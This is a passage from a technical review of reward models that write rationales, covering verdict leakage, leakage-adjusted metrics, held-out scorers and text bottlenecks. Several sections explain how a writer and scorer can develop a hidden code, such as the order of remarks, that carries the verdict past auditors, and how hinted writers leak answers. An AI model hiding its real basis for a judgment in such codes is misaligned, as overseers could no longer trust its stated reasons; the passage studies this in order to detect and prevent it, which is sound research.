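Lee and colleagues considered a hinted writer for LatentRM but rejected it, partly because training a second large language model would take considerable resources. They also thought the writer might produce spurious justifications for whatever label it received, without finding the real logic of the task. They therefore made the hinted and unhinted writers the same, which led to the Jensen bound. The writer then doesn't see the label, so the label itself can't leak into the rationale.

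Withholding the hint also has a drawback, because the writer then learns only from the successes it samples. If it solves a certain kind of problem 2 per cent of the time, eight samples will include a success for only about 15 per cent of such problems. If a hint raised the success rate to 50 per cent, that figure would rise to 99.6 per cent. Zhou and colleagues add that training on successful samples, like reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1, favours questions the model already answers well.

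Their experiments support the use of hints. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics and programming problems, using reasoning from a writer that had seen the answer. The model averaged 55.72 per cent on mathematics tests and 46.12 per cent on a mix of programming, science and general-knowledge tests. When the writer worked without the answer, the averages fell to 48.18 and 37.80 per cent. These large drops don't show directly that the gain came from hard training problems.

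Zhou and colleagues also found that the hinted writer could collapse into shortcuts that leak the answer, such as putting it directly into the reasoning. The usual ELBO trains this writer on its own samples. They instead trained it to imitate reasoning sampled from the unhinted writer, with more weight on samples that lead to correct answers. The unhinted writer was not given the answer, so its samples contain no examples of copying a hint.

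The penalty for leaking is much weaker in the next step, when the final model learns from the hinted text. Each piece of reasoning receives a weight that includes the ratio of its probability under the unhinted writer to its probability under the hinted one. This ratio is very noisy for long texts, so Zhou and colleagues use its per-token geometric mean, which reduces the noise but adds some bias. A leak with a penalty of 0.693 nats should halve the weight, but in a text of 1,000 tokens the averaged ratio lowers it by less than 0.1 per cent. Even a penalty of 42.5 nats, the size that Phan and colleagues observed, would lower it by only about 4 per cent. Preventing leakage therefore depends almost entirely on how Zhou and colleagues train the hinted writer.

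The case for hints is weaker for reward models trained on pairs of responses than for mathematics. Random guessing matches half of the labels, so eight samples nearly always include a rationale with the right verdict. Rationales with good reasons are scarce, and a hint that names the winner does not supply those reasons. Hints might help more with long rankings, since eight responses can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

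### When the scorer copies a stated verdict

A rationale can state a verdict even if its writer never sees the label. A LatentRM rationale, for example, contains written scores, and the scorer can see the scores written for earlier responses. Such a verdict is only the writer's own prediction and adds no information about the label beyond the input, so $I(Y; Z \mid X)$ is zero and the ELBO does not penalise the verdict.

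The verdict can still make the scorer's task much easier. It is short and often appears in a fixed place, so a scorer can learn to copy it long before it learns to check an argument. Once the scorer copies the verdict, the reasons before it receive a training signal only through their effect on the verdict.

Deleting the verdict shows how much of a rationale's value lies elsewhere. Return to the many pairs of advertisements in which either response may break the limit, 80 per cent of raters prefer the one that keeps to it, and the scorer cannot count. Consider two writers, both of which always pick the response that keeps to the limit:

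- The empty writer: "Both advertisements offer a quick repair. Response A is better."
- The counting writer: "Response A has 36 characters and Response B has 71, over the limit of 60. Response A is better."

With either writer, a scorer that copies the verdict and assigns it 80 per cent probability gains 0.193 nats over one that reads no rationale. The table shows how much of the gain remains when a tester replaces the last sentence with a neutral mark. It assumes that the copying scorer assigns even odds when there is no verdict to copy.

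| Writer | Full rationale | Verdict masked, new scorer trained on masked text | Verdict masked, original copying scorer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 0.193 | 0 | 0 |
| Counting | 0.193 | 0.193 | 0 |

The empty rationale looked exactly as valuable as the counted one, but all of its value came from its last four words. The new scorer shows the difference because it measures what the remaining text contains. The original scorer measures what the reward model uses, and its result for the counting writer shows that good reasons in a rationale may have no direct effect on the score. An auditor needs both figures. Confusing them would lead the auditor either to blame the writer when the scorer ignores good reasons, or to assume the scorer uses good reasons because the writer supplied them.

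### Metrics that adjust for leakage

Researchers who evaluate written explanations met this problem before reward models of this kind existed. Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, start from the idea that a good explanation should help an observer predict a model's output. They train a second model as the observer and compare its accuracy with and without the explanation. Since an explanation that states the output would score very well, they also test whether the observer can predict the output from the explanation alone. If it can, they class the explanation as leaking. Their metric averages the improvement in accuracy, $\Delta$, within each group, and gives both groups equal weight:

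$$\text{LAS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\Delta_{\text{leaking}} + \Delta_{\text{non-leaking}}\big)$$

Suppose 80 of 100 explanations leak and raise the observer's accuracy from 50 to 100 per cent, while the other 20 make no difference. The unadjusted improvement is 40 percentage points and the adjusted improvement is 25, so the adjustment reduces the reward for leaking but doesn't remove it. The adjustment also needs both leaking and non-leaking explanations. When a template requires a verdict, as those of LatentRM and RationalRewards do, almost every rationale may count as leaking, which leaves too few non-leaking ones to measure their effect.

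REV (Chen, Brahman and colleagues, 2023) instead compares each rationale with a vacuous one that merely combines the question and the answer in a sentence, such as "The better advertisement for the bicycle workshop is Response A." It measures how much usable information about the label the real rationale adds to the vacuous one. A rationale that only restates the verdict should add nothing. In standard information theory, however, good reasons would add nothing either, because the vacuous sentence already contains the label. The score can be positive only if the evaluator uses that sentence imperfectly, so it depends on the evaluator as well as the rationale.

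*RORA* (Jiang, Lu and colleagues, 2024) aims to make the evaluator resistant to leaks. It trains a small model to predict labels from rationales and finds the words on which that model depends most. It then alters those words and trains an evaluator to keep its predictions stable across the altered versions. This can catch paraphrases of the verdict that a search for "Response A is better" would miss. However, a reason such as "over the limit" may predict the label as reliably as "better" does. If the method treats both as leaks, it discards the reason along with the verdict.

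Simple deletion has the opposite weakness, since it can leave the verdict detectable. A verdict may appear in an opening sentence, a score or a summary, and an auditor has to find every copy. Sufficiency of Reasoning, a metric for question-answering models, also removes the answer before testing what remains. After any such deletion, the wording or order of the remaining text may still reveal the verdict.

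### A verdict that follows from its reasons

It is not a fault for a rationale to reach a conclusion. Suppose the prompt sets a limit of 60 characters, and the rationale correctly reports 36 for one advertisement and 71 for the other. A reader can predict the verdict before reaching it, so the rationale leaks the answer by the test that Hase and colleagues use. But a good explanation should make the answer predictable, because it gives reasons that settle the question. A metric that penalised all such predictability would favour rationales that stop before reaching a conclusion.

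It is also not necessarily a problem that the scorer reads only the conclusion, if that conclusion depends on the count. To check, an auditor can change 71 to 51 in the counting writer's text, delete everything after it and let the writer continue. If the new ending no longer faults Response B for its length and the score changes accordingly, the count affects the score through the verdict. If the new ending still faults B for breaking the limit, the count did not affect the verdict.

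## Rationales that encode the verdict, and scorers trained separately

A rationale can reveal the verdict through the order of its remarks, even after an auditor deletes every sentence that states it. Suppose a writer always comments truthfully on the clarity and accuracy of both responses, but starts with clarity when it favours Response A and with accuracy when it favours Response B. For the bicycle advertisements it might write, "Both texts are clear about the service. Both describe accurately what a workshop does." Neither sentence favours A, but a scorer trained alongside this writer can learn that clarity comes first when the writer favours A.

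This is an encoded shortcut, a feature of the rationale that lets the scorer recover the verdict without being a reason for it. Some templates would make it hard to notice. In LatentRM's template, criteria are listed in order of priority, so putting clarity first would look like a judgment that clarity matters most. The order of eight criteria could encode a full ranking of eight responses. No published experiment seems to have found such a code in a reward model trained on labels, but similar codes have appeared in closely related models.

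### How a habit becomes a code

Suppose that across many pairs A and B win equally often, the writer's view matches the label 80 per cent of the time, and the scorer alone can do no better than even odds. The writer happens to discuss clarity first 55 per cent of the time when it favours A and 45 per cent of the time when it favours B. Training can amplify this small difference.

1. The scorer picks up the pattern and gives A a probability of 0.53 after an opening about clarity and 0.47 after one about accuracy. The average log-likelihood barely improves, from −0.693 to −0.691.
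2. When the writer favours A, opening with clarity now earns 0.072 nats more on average than opening with accuracy, so the policy gradient strengthens the pattern.
3. The stronger pattern justifies more confident scores, which increase the writer's incentive.

Once the opening always matches the writer's view, the scorer gives the favoured response a probability of 80 per cent and the log-likelihood reaches −0.500. Rationales with correct character counts reached the same value in the earlier example. The objective does not favour the count over the code, because any reversible recoding has the same likelihood.

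If the early accident had gone the other way, an opening about clarity would have come to mean B. A scorer trained with that reversed code would score these rationales at −1.332, while one that had learned neither code would stay at −0.693. The incentive to encode the verdict is weaker when the scorer can judge the pairs directly from the responses, so the risk is greatest on the difficult comparisons where developers most want a rationale.

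### A single pixel can carry the class

The formal precedent comes from models that explain a prediction by selecting parts of the input. A selector picks a few features, such as pixels, and a predictor sees only those, with the rest blanked out. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) showed in *Have We Learned to Explain?* what can go wrong when the two learn together. Their objective, with $s$ for the selection and $m(x, s)$ for the masked input, is

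$$\mathbb{E}_{x,y}\,\mathbb{E}_{s \sim q(s \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid m(x, s)) - \lambda R(s)\big]$$

The penalty $R(s)$ grows with the number of selected features. Apart from this penalty, the objective is the Jensen bound for a scorer whose only input is the rationale, which here is the masked input.

Suppose the input determines the class with certainty and there are at least as many features as classes. At the optimum, the selector then picks at most one feature per input. The proof constructs a code:

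1. Assign a different feature to each class. The selector works out the class from the whole input and selects the feature assigned to it.
2. The predictor ignores the value of that feature and reads the class from its position. Its predictions are perfect, so the log-likelihood is at its maximum of zero.
3. Selecting more features cannot improve the predictions but increases the penalty, so no optimum selects more than one.

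The argument extends to uncertain labels, because different selections can encode different probabilities. A 28 by 28 image has 784 pixels, and there are 307,721 ways to select at most two of them, which is enough to encode fine differences in confidence.

L2X, a method of this type, did almost exactly this on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. When Jethani and colleagues let it select one pixel per image, its predictor identified 96.0 per cent of the digits correctly, compared with 97.8 per cent for a model that saw whole images.

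They also proved that jointly trained selectors tend to omit features whose only role is to determine which other features matter. In their medical example, a blood test for heart damage determines whether a heart scan or a chest X-ray is more informative about a patient's risk of death. The selector can show only the relevant image, and the predictor infers the blood result from which image it receives. Similarly, a rationale could criticise Response B's length without mentioning the prompt's length limit, if the scorer had learned that the writer mentions length only when a limit applies.

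### Failures in extracted rationales

Rationales made by selecting words from a text can fail in the same way. *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) calls this degeneration and gives a simple example in which the selector picks the first word of a text for one class and the last word for the other. The paper also tried giving the selector the label that a classifier predicted from the full text. This can make degeneration worse, because the selector then only has to transmit that label, for instance by highlighting full stops in positive reviews and commas in negative ones. A verdict-first writer similarly starts with a verdict that its rationale can encode.

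The paper's remedy is a third model trained to predict the label from the unselected words. The selector's reward is higher when this model fails, so the selector has to choose the informative words. Free-text rationales have no equivalent set of unselected words, because writing one removes nothing from the advertisements, which remain just as informative whatever the rationale contains.

Joint training can also get stuck on poor evidence when the rationales contain no apparent code for the verdict. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this interlocking in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*. Suppose the selector first chooses the less informative of two sentences, and the predictor learns only from that sentence. If the selector switches to the better sentence, the predictor does badly on it, so the selector switches back. In their illustrative payoffs,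 both models get −1 when they both use the better sentence and −2 when they both use the worse one. If they start from the worse sentence, the payoff is −10 when only the selector switches and −20 when only the predictor switches.

To provoke this, Yu and colleagues added a comma or a full stop to the start of beer reviews, chosen to match the label 80 per cent of the time. The task was to predict whether the reviewer liked the beer's palate, which the first sentence almost never discusses. The jointly trained model selected the first sentence in every test review. Compared with the same method on unaltered reviews, accuracy was only 1.8 points lower, at 82.0 per cent, but the F1 score for overlap with human annotations was 0.6 out of 100, down from 51.0.

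They trace the problem to the shape of the loss. For a fixed predictor, the loss is an average over possible selections, so it is linear in their probabilities. When each selector is paired with its best predictor, the loss is the minimum of many linear functions, which is concave. A concave loss can have several local minima at the extremes, where the selector always makes the same choice, and training may stop at a bad one. The argument also applies to free-text rationales, because the Jensen bound is an average over the texts a writer might produce.

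Their remedy, A2R, adds a predictor that reads a weighted mixture of all the sentences, which gives the selector feedback on sentences it rarely picks. On the altered palate reviews, A2R raised the F1 score from 0.6 to 43.5. But it scored only 0.6 when the researchers first trained the ordinary predictor on opening sentences alone for 20 passes through the data.

### From selected features to free text

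Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) give a general definition in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*. A selected feature offers two pieces of information, its value and the fact that the selector chose it. If $v$ is a set of features, $x_v$ their values and $E_v$ an indicator that the selector chose exactly that set, an explanation encodes when, for some selections that actually occur,

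$$y \not\perp E_v \mid x_v$$

The label and the choice are still dependent once the values are known. In the paper's example, an explanation of a diagnosis shows the patient's height when pneumonia is likely and hair colour when a cold is likely. Height and hair colour are unrelated to the illness, but the choice between them reveals the diagnosis. The case of the two openings has the same structure, with clarity and accuracy in place of height and hair colour.

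Encoding can occur without joint training. Puli and colleagues gave Meta's language model Llama 3 reviews such as "My day was resplendent and the movie was hollow", followed either by "That is it" or by an instruction to reverse the adjectives. They asked the model for the sentiment about the film and for all the words it had based its selection on. In more than 70 per cent of the data, Llama 3 chose the adjective that described the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective that was.

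The core mechanism also applies to free text. A writer can present the same content in many ways, for example by varying order, length, synonyms and emphasis, and a scorer that learns from the writer's output can learn what each choice signals. Free text allows far more of these choices than a mask over pixels.

The single-feature proof does not apply directly to reward models. Their scorers usually see the responses as well as the rationale, and the writer's training usually has no per-remark penalty to push it towards the shortest possible code. A pretrained language model also starts with the ordinary meanings of words, whereas the selector and predictor in these experiments had no existing conventions to abandon.

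The definition is also hard to apply to free-text rationales. Selected features are copied from the input, so their values are always accurate, but a written remark can be false. People also have good reasons for choosing what to mention. A reviewer who opens with the broken limit tells readers that it was decisive. A strict version of the definition could flag that emphasis as encoding, even though it is part of what the rationale communicates. Puli and colleagues leave this extension to future work.

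### Training the scorer on text the writer did not choose

Jethani and colleagues prevent the predictor from learning patterns in the selector's choices. They train an evaluator, EVAL-X, on random subsets of the input, keeping or hiding each feature with probability one half. The positions of the kept features then carry no information about the label, so the evaluator can learn only from their values. At its optimum, it gives the true probability of the label given any subset. Their explanation method, REAL-X, trains its predictor in the same way and rewards the selector for choices that improve its predictions.

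The table shows results on MNIST. INVASE is another published method that trains the selector and predictor jointly. BASE-X is a control that also trains them jointly but uses the same optimisation procedure as REAL-X.

| Method | Accuracy with its own predictor (%) | Accuracy with EVAL-X (%) |
|---|---|---|
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0 | 11.4 |
| INVASE | 93.1 | 50.3 |
| BASE-X | 92.8 | 56.9 |
| REAL-X | 93.8 | 86.7 |

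With ten digits to choose from, 11.4 per cent is close to guessing. REAL-X has an advantage in this comparison because EVAL-X is trained in the same way as REAL-X's own predictor. Two radiologists provided more independent evidence by ranking the methods' explanations of 50 chest X-rays. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the next best, BASE-X, had 2.29.

A reward model needs a different source of variety, because there is no obvious random rationale. One option is to train the scorer first and then freeze it. Jethani and colleagues found that training the predictor first worked about as well as training it alongside the selector. In the example with the two openings, a scorer frozen at even odds would give the writer no reward for opening with clarity. But the scorer has to be frozen before a code forms, and even then the writer can still learn wording that the scorer overrates.

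Developers can also train the scorer on rationales by other writers, ideally with arguments for both responses in each pair. To randomise the form of the rationales, they could shuffle and paraphrase the remarks before the scorer sees them. This would break a code that signals the verdict through how a rationale opens, but not codes in features the developer did not think to randomise. These changes may also reduce accuracy. The responses CLoud selected won less often when its scoring head was trained on a larger model's critiques instead of its own. The head may have lost useful familiarity with the writer's style, a private convention shared with the writer, or both.

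A separate network is not a held-out scorer if it learns from the same writer's text. *Don't be fooled* (2023) warns that evaluators retrained on altered inputs can reward explanations that encode the label in the locations of removed features. The earlier test for stated verdicts has the same weakness, because its new scorer is trained on masked rationales and could learn what the openings mean. *CDRRM* (2026) trains a separate judge for written criteria, but that judge is not a held-out scorer either, because it learns from justifications based on the same generator's criteria.

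LatentRM's rationales could be run through the multitask baseline's scorer, which learned from the same labels but with a different writer. This test would require no further training. A large drop in likelihood would suggest that LatentRM's scorer depends on patterns specific to its own writer.

### New examples do not replace a new scorer

Testing on held-out examples shows whether a model has memorised its training labels, but it does not reveal a code, which works equally well on new pairs because the writer and scorer both still use it. In the example with the two openings, the log-likelihood on new pairs would still be −0.500. L2X's 96.0 per cent came from 10,000 test images not used in its training, and the code became visible only when another model was given the selected pixels.

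A held-out scorer tested on the writer's training pairs could reveal a private code but might miss memorised labels. An auditor therefore needs to test a held-out scorer on new pairs.

### A second reader in the training loop

Qiu, Guan and colleagues (2026) use a held-out reader to train a preference model in *Rationale Matters*. Their model, Proxy-GRM, compares two answers to a question about an image. It writes a rubric, meaning a list of criteria for the comparison, then an evaluation and a verdict. A frozen second model receives the question, the image, both answers and the rubric, but not the evaluation or the verdict, and has to predict the preferred answer. The writer's reward is

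$$r = r_{\text{verdict}} + r_{\text{reader}} + 0.5\, r_{\text{format}}$$

The first two terms are +1 for a correct prediction and −1 otherwise. The format term is 1 if the output follows the template and 0 if not.

Adding the second reader raised accuracy on VL-RewardBench from 72.17 to 75.22 per cent, or about 38 more correct pairs out of 1,247. It made almost no difference on two other benchmarks, with 85.28 against 85.62 per cent on one and 82.94 per cent both times on the other.

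Qiu and colleagues also gave the rubrics to other models and measured those models' accuracy on VL-RewardBench, in per cent.

| Model reading the rubric | Rubric from a writer trained without a second reader | Rubric from a writer trained with one |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.33 | 54.13 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 66.37 | 66.80 |
| Unified-Reward-SFT | 67.84 | 69.86 |

Unified-Reward-SFT reached 66.10 per cent without any generated rubric. It did better with rubrics from the writer trained without a second reader, which is evidence that those rubrics were not mainly a private code. Training the writer with a second reader added another 2.02 points. The two Qwen models are a less independent check, because the writer and the second reader both started from the 7B Qwen model.

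The results depended on the choice of reader. A 3-billion-parameter reader lowered accuracy on the MM-RLHF benchmark to 76.48 per cent, compared with 82.94 in the main results for training without a reader. A reader trained further with rewards for correct verdicts also helped less than one that had only imitated a stronger model's evaluations, with 73.38 per cent on VL-RewardBench against 75.22. Qiu and colleagues suspect that outcome-only training makes a reader's evaluations less faithful to the rubric, which is plausible, though they don't test it directly. A reader that can judge the answers unaided may ignore the rubric. All seven rubrics sampled for a question would then get the same reader reward, and because the training algorithm compares rewards within the group, that reward would provide no information about the rubrics' quality.

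In deployment, Proxy-GRM still produces the verdict, not the second reader. The extra reward encourages rubrics that another model can use, but Proxy-GRM could write such a rubric and base its verdict on something else. REAL-X avoids this problem because its held-out predictor makes the actual prediction. To do the same, a reward model would need to have the held-out scorer produce the final score.

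Other developers use related checks more cautiously. *Auto-Rubric as Reward* (2026) refines or discards rubrics that do not lead a verifier to the human preference, and calls this a "weak safeguard" against self-reinforcing errors. *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a rubric can favour the preferred reply without weighting each criterion correctly. It therefore adds a reward for ranking those weights in line with the support strategies in the preferred reply, which brings in information that the preference label lacks.

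### What a held-out scorer accepts and what it misreads

The table compares the two kinds of scorer on rationales for the bicycle advertisements. It assumes that both scorers rely on the text and do not judge the advertisements directly.

| Rationale | Scorer trained with the writer | Held-out scorer |
|---|---|---|
| "B runs to 71 characters, over the limit of 60." | Favours A | Favours A |
| True remarks about both, with clarity first | Favours A | No preference |
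| "Response A is better." | Favours A | Favours A |
| "A sounds crisp and professional. B gushes." | Favours A | Favours A |
| A sound argument in an unfamiliar notation | Favours A | No preference |

A held-out scorer still predicts the score from a stated verdict, as any competent reader would, so an auditor still has to mask such statements. It also relies on stereotypes it shares with the writer. For example, "crisp" and "gushes" lead most models trained on human text to predict a winner, even if the real fault is the broken limit.

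*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) shows how well explanations can score through shared associations alone. The paper built fake explanations by selecting words from film reviews that generally go with the label a model had predicted, using no other information about how the model worked. From only ten words per explanation, EVAL-X predicted the label with 83.7 per cent accuracy, too high to reveal that the explanations were fake. EVAL-X's training makes the choice of positions uninformative, but still rewards learning that some words usually accompany praise.

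Requiring rationales to be short can also favour encoding. Suppose the better response depends on length when the prompt sets a length limit and on tone when it does not. A rationale with room for one remark mentions whichever applies, but never the limit. Puli and colleagues analyse a case with this structure, in which the relevant feature predicts the label 90 per cent of the time and the irrelevant one does no better than chance. If prompts with and without a limit are equally common, a held-out scorer that reads only the remark gives this rationale −0.441 nats. A rationale that always reports length encodes nothing but gets only −0.611. One that mentions both the limit and the relevant feature would get −0.325, so EVAL-X ranks the explanations correctly only if the rationale has room for both. When Puli and colleagues restricted REAL-X to one of four image patches, it produced the encoding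 explanation on the whole dataset.

They therefore subtract a penalty for the information that the choice of features carries beyond the features' values. With a large enough penalty, every encoding explanation scores below every non-encoding one. Estimating the penalty requires a model that predicts which features the selector will choose. Nobody has yet defined an equivalent penalty for free text.

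Unfamiliar reasoning causes the opposite error. A held-out scorer may give even odds after a correct proof because it cannot follow the notation, just as it would after coded remarks. If its score is also the writer's reward, training favours arguments the scorer can already follow, and a weak scorer can make the writer worse, as Proxy-GRM's 3-billion-parameter scorer did. When the score drops with a held-out scorer, an auditor can have someone restate the argument in plain words, without adding reasons, and shuffle its points. If the scorer then recovers the verdict, the reasons were in the text but the scorer could not follow the notation. Otherwise, the rationale may still contain a code, or the argument may be too difficult for that scorer in any wording.

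## Letting the scorer read only the rationale

A scorer that never sees the two bicycle advertisements cannot react to the exclamation mark in Response B unless something in the rationale reflects it. This is the purpose of a bottleneck, a design in which the scorer receives the rationale but not the input. In the Jensen bound, $p(y \mid z)$ then replaces $p(y \mid x, z)$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{z \sim p(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(y \mid z)\big]$$

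The causal graph loses its direct path from the input to the score, and only the path through the text remains.

### What the design guarantees

Two inputs that lead to the same rationale get the same score, so any effect of the responses on the score must pass through the rationale. This holds before, during and after training, because it depends only on what the scorer receives.

The guarantee fails if the scorer reuses the writer's internal states. The writer computes a state for each token of the rationale with both advertisements in its context, so a scoring head that reads those states still receives information from the advertisements, even if the developer has deleted them from the visible text. The developer has to pass on only the rationale's words and have the scorer process them from scratch. The prompt can stay in the scorer's context if the order of the responses is random,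 since the prompt alone then doesn't indicate whether A or B won.

A bottleneck also changes the highest likelihood the system can reach. Averaged over the data, the objective cannot exceed $-H(Y \mid Z)$. The rationale adds no information about the label once the input is known, so

$$-H(Y \mid Z) = -H(Y \mid X) - I(X; Y \mid Z)$$

The last term is the information about the label that the input contains and the rationale leaves out. Even a scorer with unlimited computation now needs the rationale. If the rationale is the filler "Both responses deserve careful consideration", a scorer that also sees the advertisements can still judge them directly, but a calibrated scorer in a bottleneck would give even odds.

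A scorer that reads only the rationale cannot ignore the text and favour the shorter advertisement. It can still mark down whichever response the text names first, because the order of the names is part of the text. The restriction also does not constrain how the writer arrives at a verdict, so the scorer can use a rationale written to justify a verdict already chosen as easily as any other.

A rationale can even include the entire input. The two advertisements total 107 characters, so a rationale could quote both in full, and the scorer could score the quotations and ignore the comments around them. LatentRM's template encourages quotations, so a version whose scorer reads only the rationale might well do this.

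### Why a length limit does not close the gap

Limiting the rationale's length cannot exclude the verdict while leaving room for reasons, because a verdict takes up less room than a reason. A choice between two responses needs at most one bit. Four responses have 24 possible strict rankings, which takes $\log_2 24$, or about 4.6 bits, and eight responses need about 15.3. A single token from a vocabulary of 100,000 can carry up to 16.6 bits, enough in principle for any of these, while the sentence "Response B runs to 71 characters, over the limit of 60" takes more than ten tokens.

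A length limit on the rationale helps keep the model from copying out the target when the target is longer than the rationale. In *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024) had a model read 200 tokens of a Wikipedia article, write at most 50 tokens, and predict the article's next 100 tokens from those 50 alone. The model could not fit the full target into half as many tokens. Preference labels are far too short for a length limit to prevent copying in this way.

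For questions with short answers, Viteri and colleagues argue instead that a model cannot reliably solve a hard problem while it reads the question, so it has to use the text to work out the answer and not just to store it. This argument is convincing for a sum of fifteen numbers but weaker for preference labels, because a score-only model predicts many of them in a single pass.

### Markovian Transformers

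In the question-answering experiments, the model reads a question and writes 50 to 150 tokens of reasoning, depending on the task. The same model then assigns a probability to the correct answer with only that reasoning in its context. The reward is the log of this probability minus the log probability that a frozen copy of the original model assigns to the correct answer when given only its own reasoning.

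Each batch contains several attempts at one question, and the algorithm compares their rewards. The frozen copy contributes the same value to every reward in a batch, so that value cancels out. The objective is therefore the Jensen bound with the input removed, apart from a rescaling of the rewards and a KL penalty for drifting from the original model. The network learns to write rationales with a policy gradient and to read them with an ordinary gradient through the answer's probability.

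The control uses the same training but lets the model see the question when it answers. The table shows accuracy in per cent for Llama 3.1 8B. GSM8K and SVAMP contain mathematics word problems, ARC-Challenge contains science questions, and MMLU covers many academic subjects.

| Test | Before training | Bottleneck | Question visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 19.6 | 57.1 | 63.3 |
| ARC-Challenge | 36.1 | 79.9 | 78.6 |
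| Sums of fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 98.0 | 97.0 |
| MMLU | 21.4 | 55.5 | 68.7 |
| SVAMP | 18.0 | 42.3 | 43.3 |
| Mean | 19.2 | 66.6 | 70.2 |

The bottleneck lowers scores by 3.6 points on average, mostly because of MMLU. Without MMLU the average drop is 1.2 points, and on three of the remaining four tests the difference is within the margins of error. The reasoning probably improved less than the gains over the untrained model suggest. The untrained model scores 21.4 per cent on MMLU, below the 25 per cent expected from guessing among four options, so some of the improvement may come from learning to write text that makes sense without the question.

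In one training example, the largest frog weighs 120 pounds, ten times as much as the smallest, and the task is to find the difference. The original model set up an equation and ran out of room. The trained model divided 120 by 10, subtracted 12 from 120, and ended by stating that the largest frog weighs 108 pounds more. This reasoning is sound, and a person can check it. But a scorer would also answer correctly if it read only the last sentence.

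### What the corruption tests show

Viteri and colleagues tested how much each model relied on its reasoning text by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. On the Wikipedia task, the log-probability of the correct continuation fell further in the bottlenecked model than in the control. The extra drop averaged 0.235 nats when they corrupted 20 per cent of the text and 0.981 nats when they corrupted all of it.

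At full corruption this is nearly inevitable, because the control still has the original passage and the bottlenecked model has nothing. The results at low corruption are more informative. Deleting a fifth of the tokens produced an extra drop of 0.459 nats, while removing the first fifth produced none.

On the question-answering tests, corruption lowered the bottlenecked model's accuracy by an average of 8.9 percentage points more than the control's. The extra loss was 25.0 points on ARC-Challenge, 11.2 on SVAMP, 5.3 on GSM8K and 4.4 on MMLU. On the sums, the control lost 1.5 points more than the bottlenecked model, and both models lost about half of their correct answers when a fifth of the characters changed. A model with access to the question may therefore rely just as heavily on its written steps if it cannot answer correctly without them.

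One ARC-Challenge result is less reassuring. Cutting text from the beginning of the rationale produced an extra loss of 43.9 points, while cutting from the end produced an extra loss of only 6.9. A model that states its answer early and then elaborates would be expected to show this pattern. The figures are differences between two models, so they don't establish that this is happening, but reading a sample of the rationales would quickly show whether it is.

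Llama's reasoning on GSM8K also helped other models predict the answers, including GPT-2, which is probably too small to decode a sophisticated hidden message. As training improved Llama's own predictions from the text, the other models' predictions improved too. This is good evidence against a private code shared by the writer and scorer, but not against the reasoning simply stating the answer, since any model that reads "108" will predict 108.

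Viteri and colleagues accept that a writer could in principle compute the answer and store it in the text in a hidden code. They rely on the KL penalty and the natural tendencies of gradient descent to make ordinary language easier to learn than such a code. They also accept that the model could settle on an answer while reading the question and justify it afterwards, and they do not claim full faithfulness.

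Their penalty coefficient of 0.1 is large compared with the 0.001 that Lee and colleagues report for their comparison models, but it may still be too small. At this rate, the code in which the writer opens with the advertisement it prefers would incur a penalty of 0.069 nats. It gains 0.193 nats of likelihood when the writer's view matches the label 80 per cent of the time and the scorer has no other clue. The exact trade-off depends on how training rescales the rewards, but on these figures the gain is almost three times the penalty.

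The penalty is more useful for breaking ties. If the pretrained model is likely to write a sound argument, that argument is penalised less than a code that gives the score the same likelihood. However, pretrained models also readily write "Response A is better", so the penalty does little to discourage rationales that state the verdict.

### Scoring images from text alone

A model can write down the exact working for a sum, but a reward model often judges qualities that are hard to put into words, such as image quality. Li and Nishida (2026), in *Understanding Pure Textual Reasoning for Blind Image Quality Assessment*, studied models that write about an image and predict the quality rating people gave it. They then removed the image and had the models predict the rating from their own text.

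They started with a 7-billion-parameter model trained only on ratings, then trained it further in three ways. The first rewarded predictions made from the text alone. The second had the model predict the rating twice, once with the image and once from the text. The third showed the writer the true rating during training and asked for text that would let the model recover it. Each cell in the table gives the Pearson correlation with human ratings, which compares values, followed by the Spearman correlation, which compares their order. Both are averaged over six datasets.

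| Training | Scored with the image | Scored from the text |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings only | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.737 / 0.714 |
| Text-only prediction | 0.801 / 0.790 | 0.735 / 0.712 |
| Prediction with and without the image | 0.803 / 0.789 | 0.783 / 0.762 |
| Writer sees the true rating | 0.804 / 0.791 | 0.742 / 0.725 |

The original model loses 0.064 and 0.076 without the image. Its text therefore contains most of what it needs to predict the ratings, but the model seems to make little use of the text when the image is available. Li and Nishida found that attention to the image dominated the prediction almost entirely. Attention weights are weak evidence about causes, but this result is what one would expect from a scorer that can predict ratings directly from the image.

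Training with a strict bottleneck did not help, but predicting twice reduced the losses to 0.020 and 0.027. Li and Nishida suggest that an image contains finer detail than text, so a model that loses the image during scoring has trouble learning to reason effectively. For a reward model, this suggests training the scorer with the responses sometimes present and sometimes absent, although such a scorer has a bottleneck only when they are absent.

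The improved model paid more attention to words such as "good", "moderate" and "average", which are close to verdicts. Removing those three words, along with "poor" and "decent", lowered its correlations only to 0.780 and 0.760. Li and Nishida conclude that the model also uses less obvious cues. They are probably right, but the remaining text can express the same verdict in many ways without those five words.

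### Leakage in concept bottlenecks

Nobody has labelled what a free-text rationale ought to contain, so unintended information in it is hard to measure. Concept bottleneck models are easier to study because their intermediate variables have names and labels. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) describes a network that first predicts concepts such as "bone spurs" from an X-ray and then predicts the severity of arthritis from those concepts alone. Training pushes each predicted concept towards its human label, whereas a reward model's rationales have no such labels to constrain them.

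Concepts nevertheless carry more information than their names suggest. Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021), in *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, trained a network on the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5", using handwritten digits that included no fours or fives. A second network then had to tell odd digits from even ones using only the two predicted probabilities. Both concepts are false for every image, so its accuracy should have been 50 per cent, but it was 69 per cent.

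The first network had never trained on the odd-or-even task, so the two networks had not developed a code together. The information leaked because a probability also reflects how much a digit resembles a four or a five, which happens to help separate odd digits from even ones.

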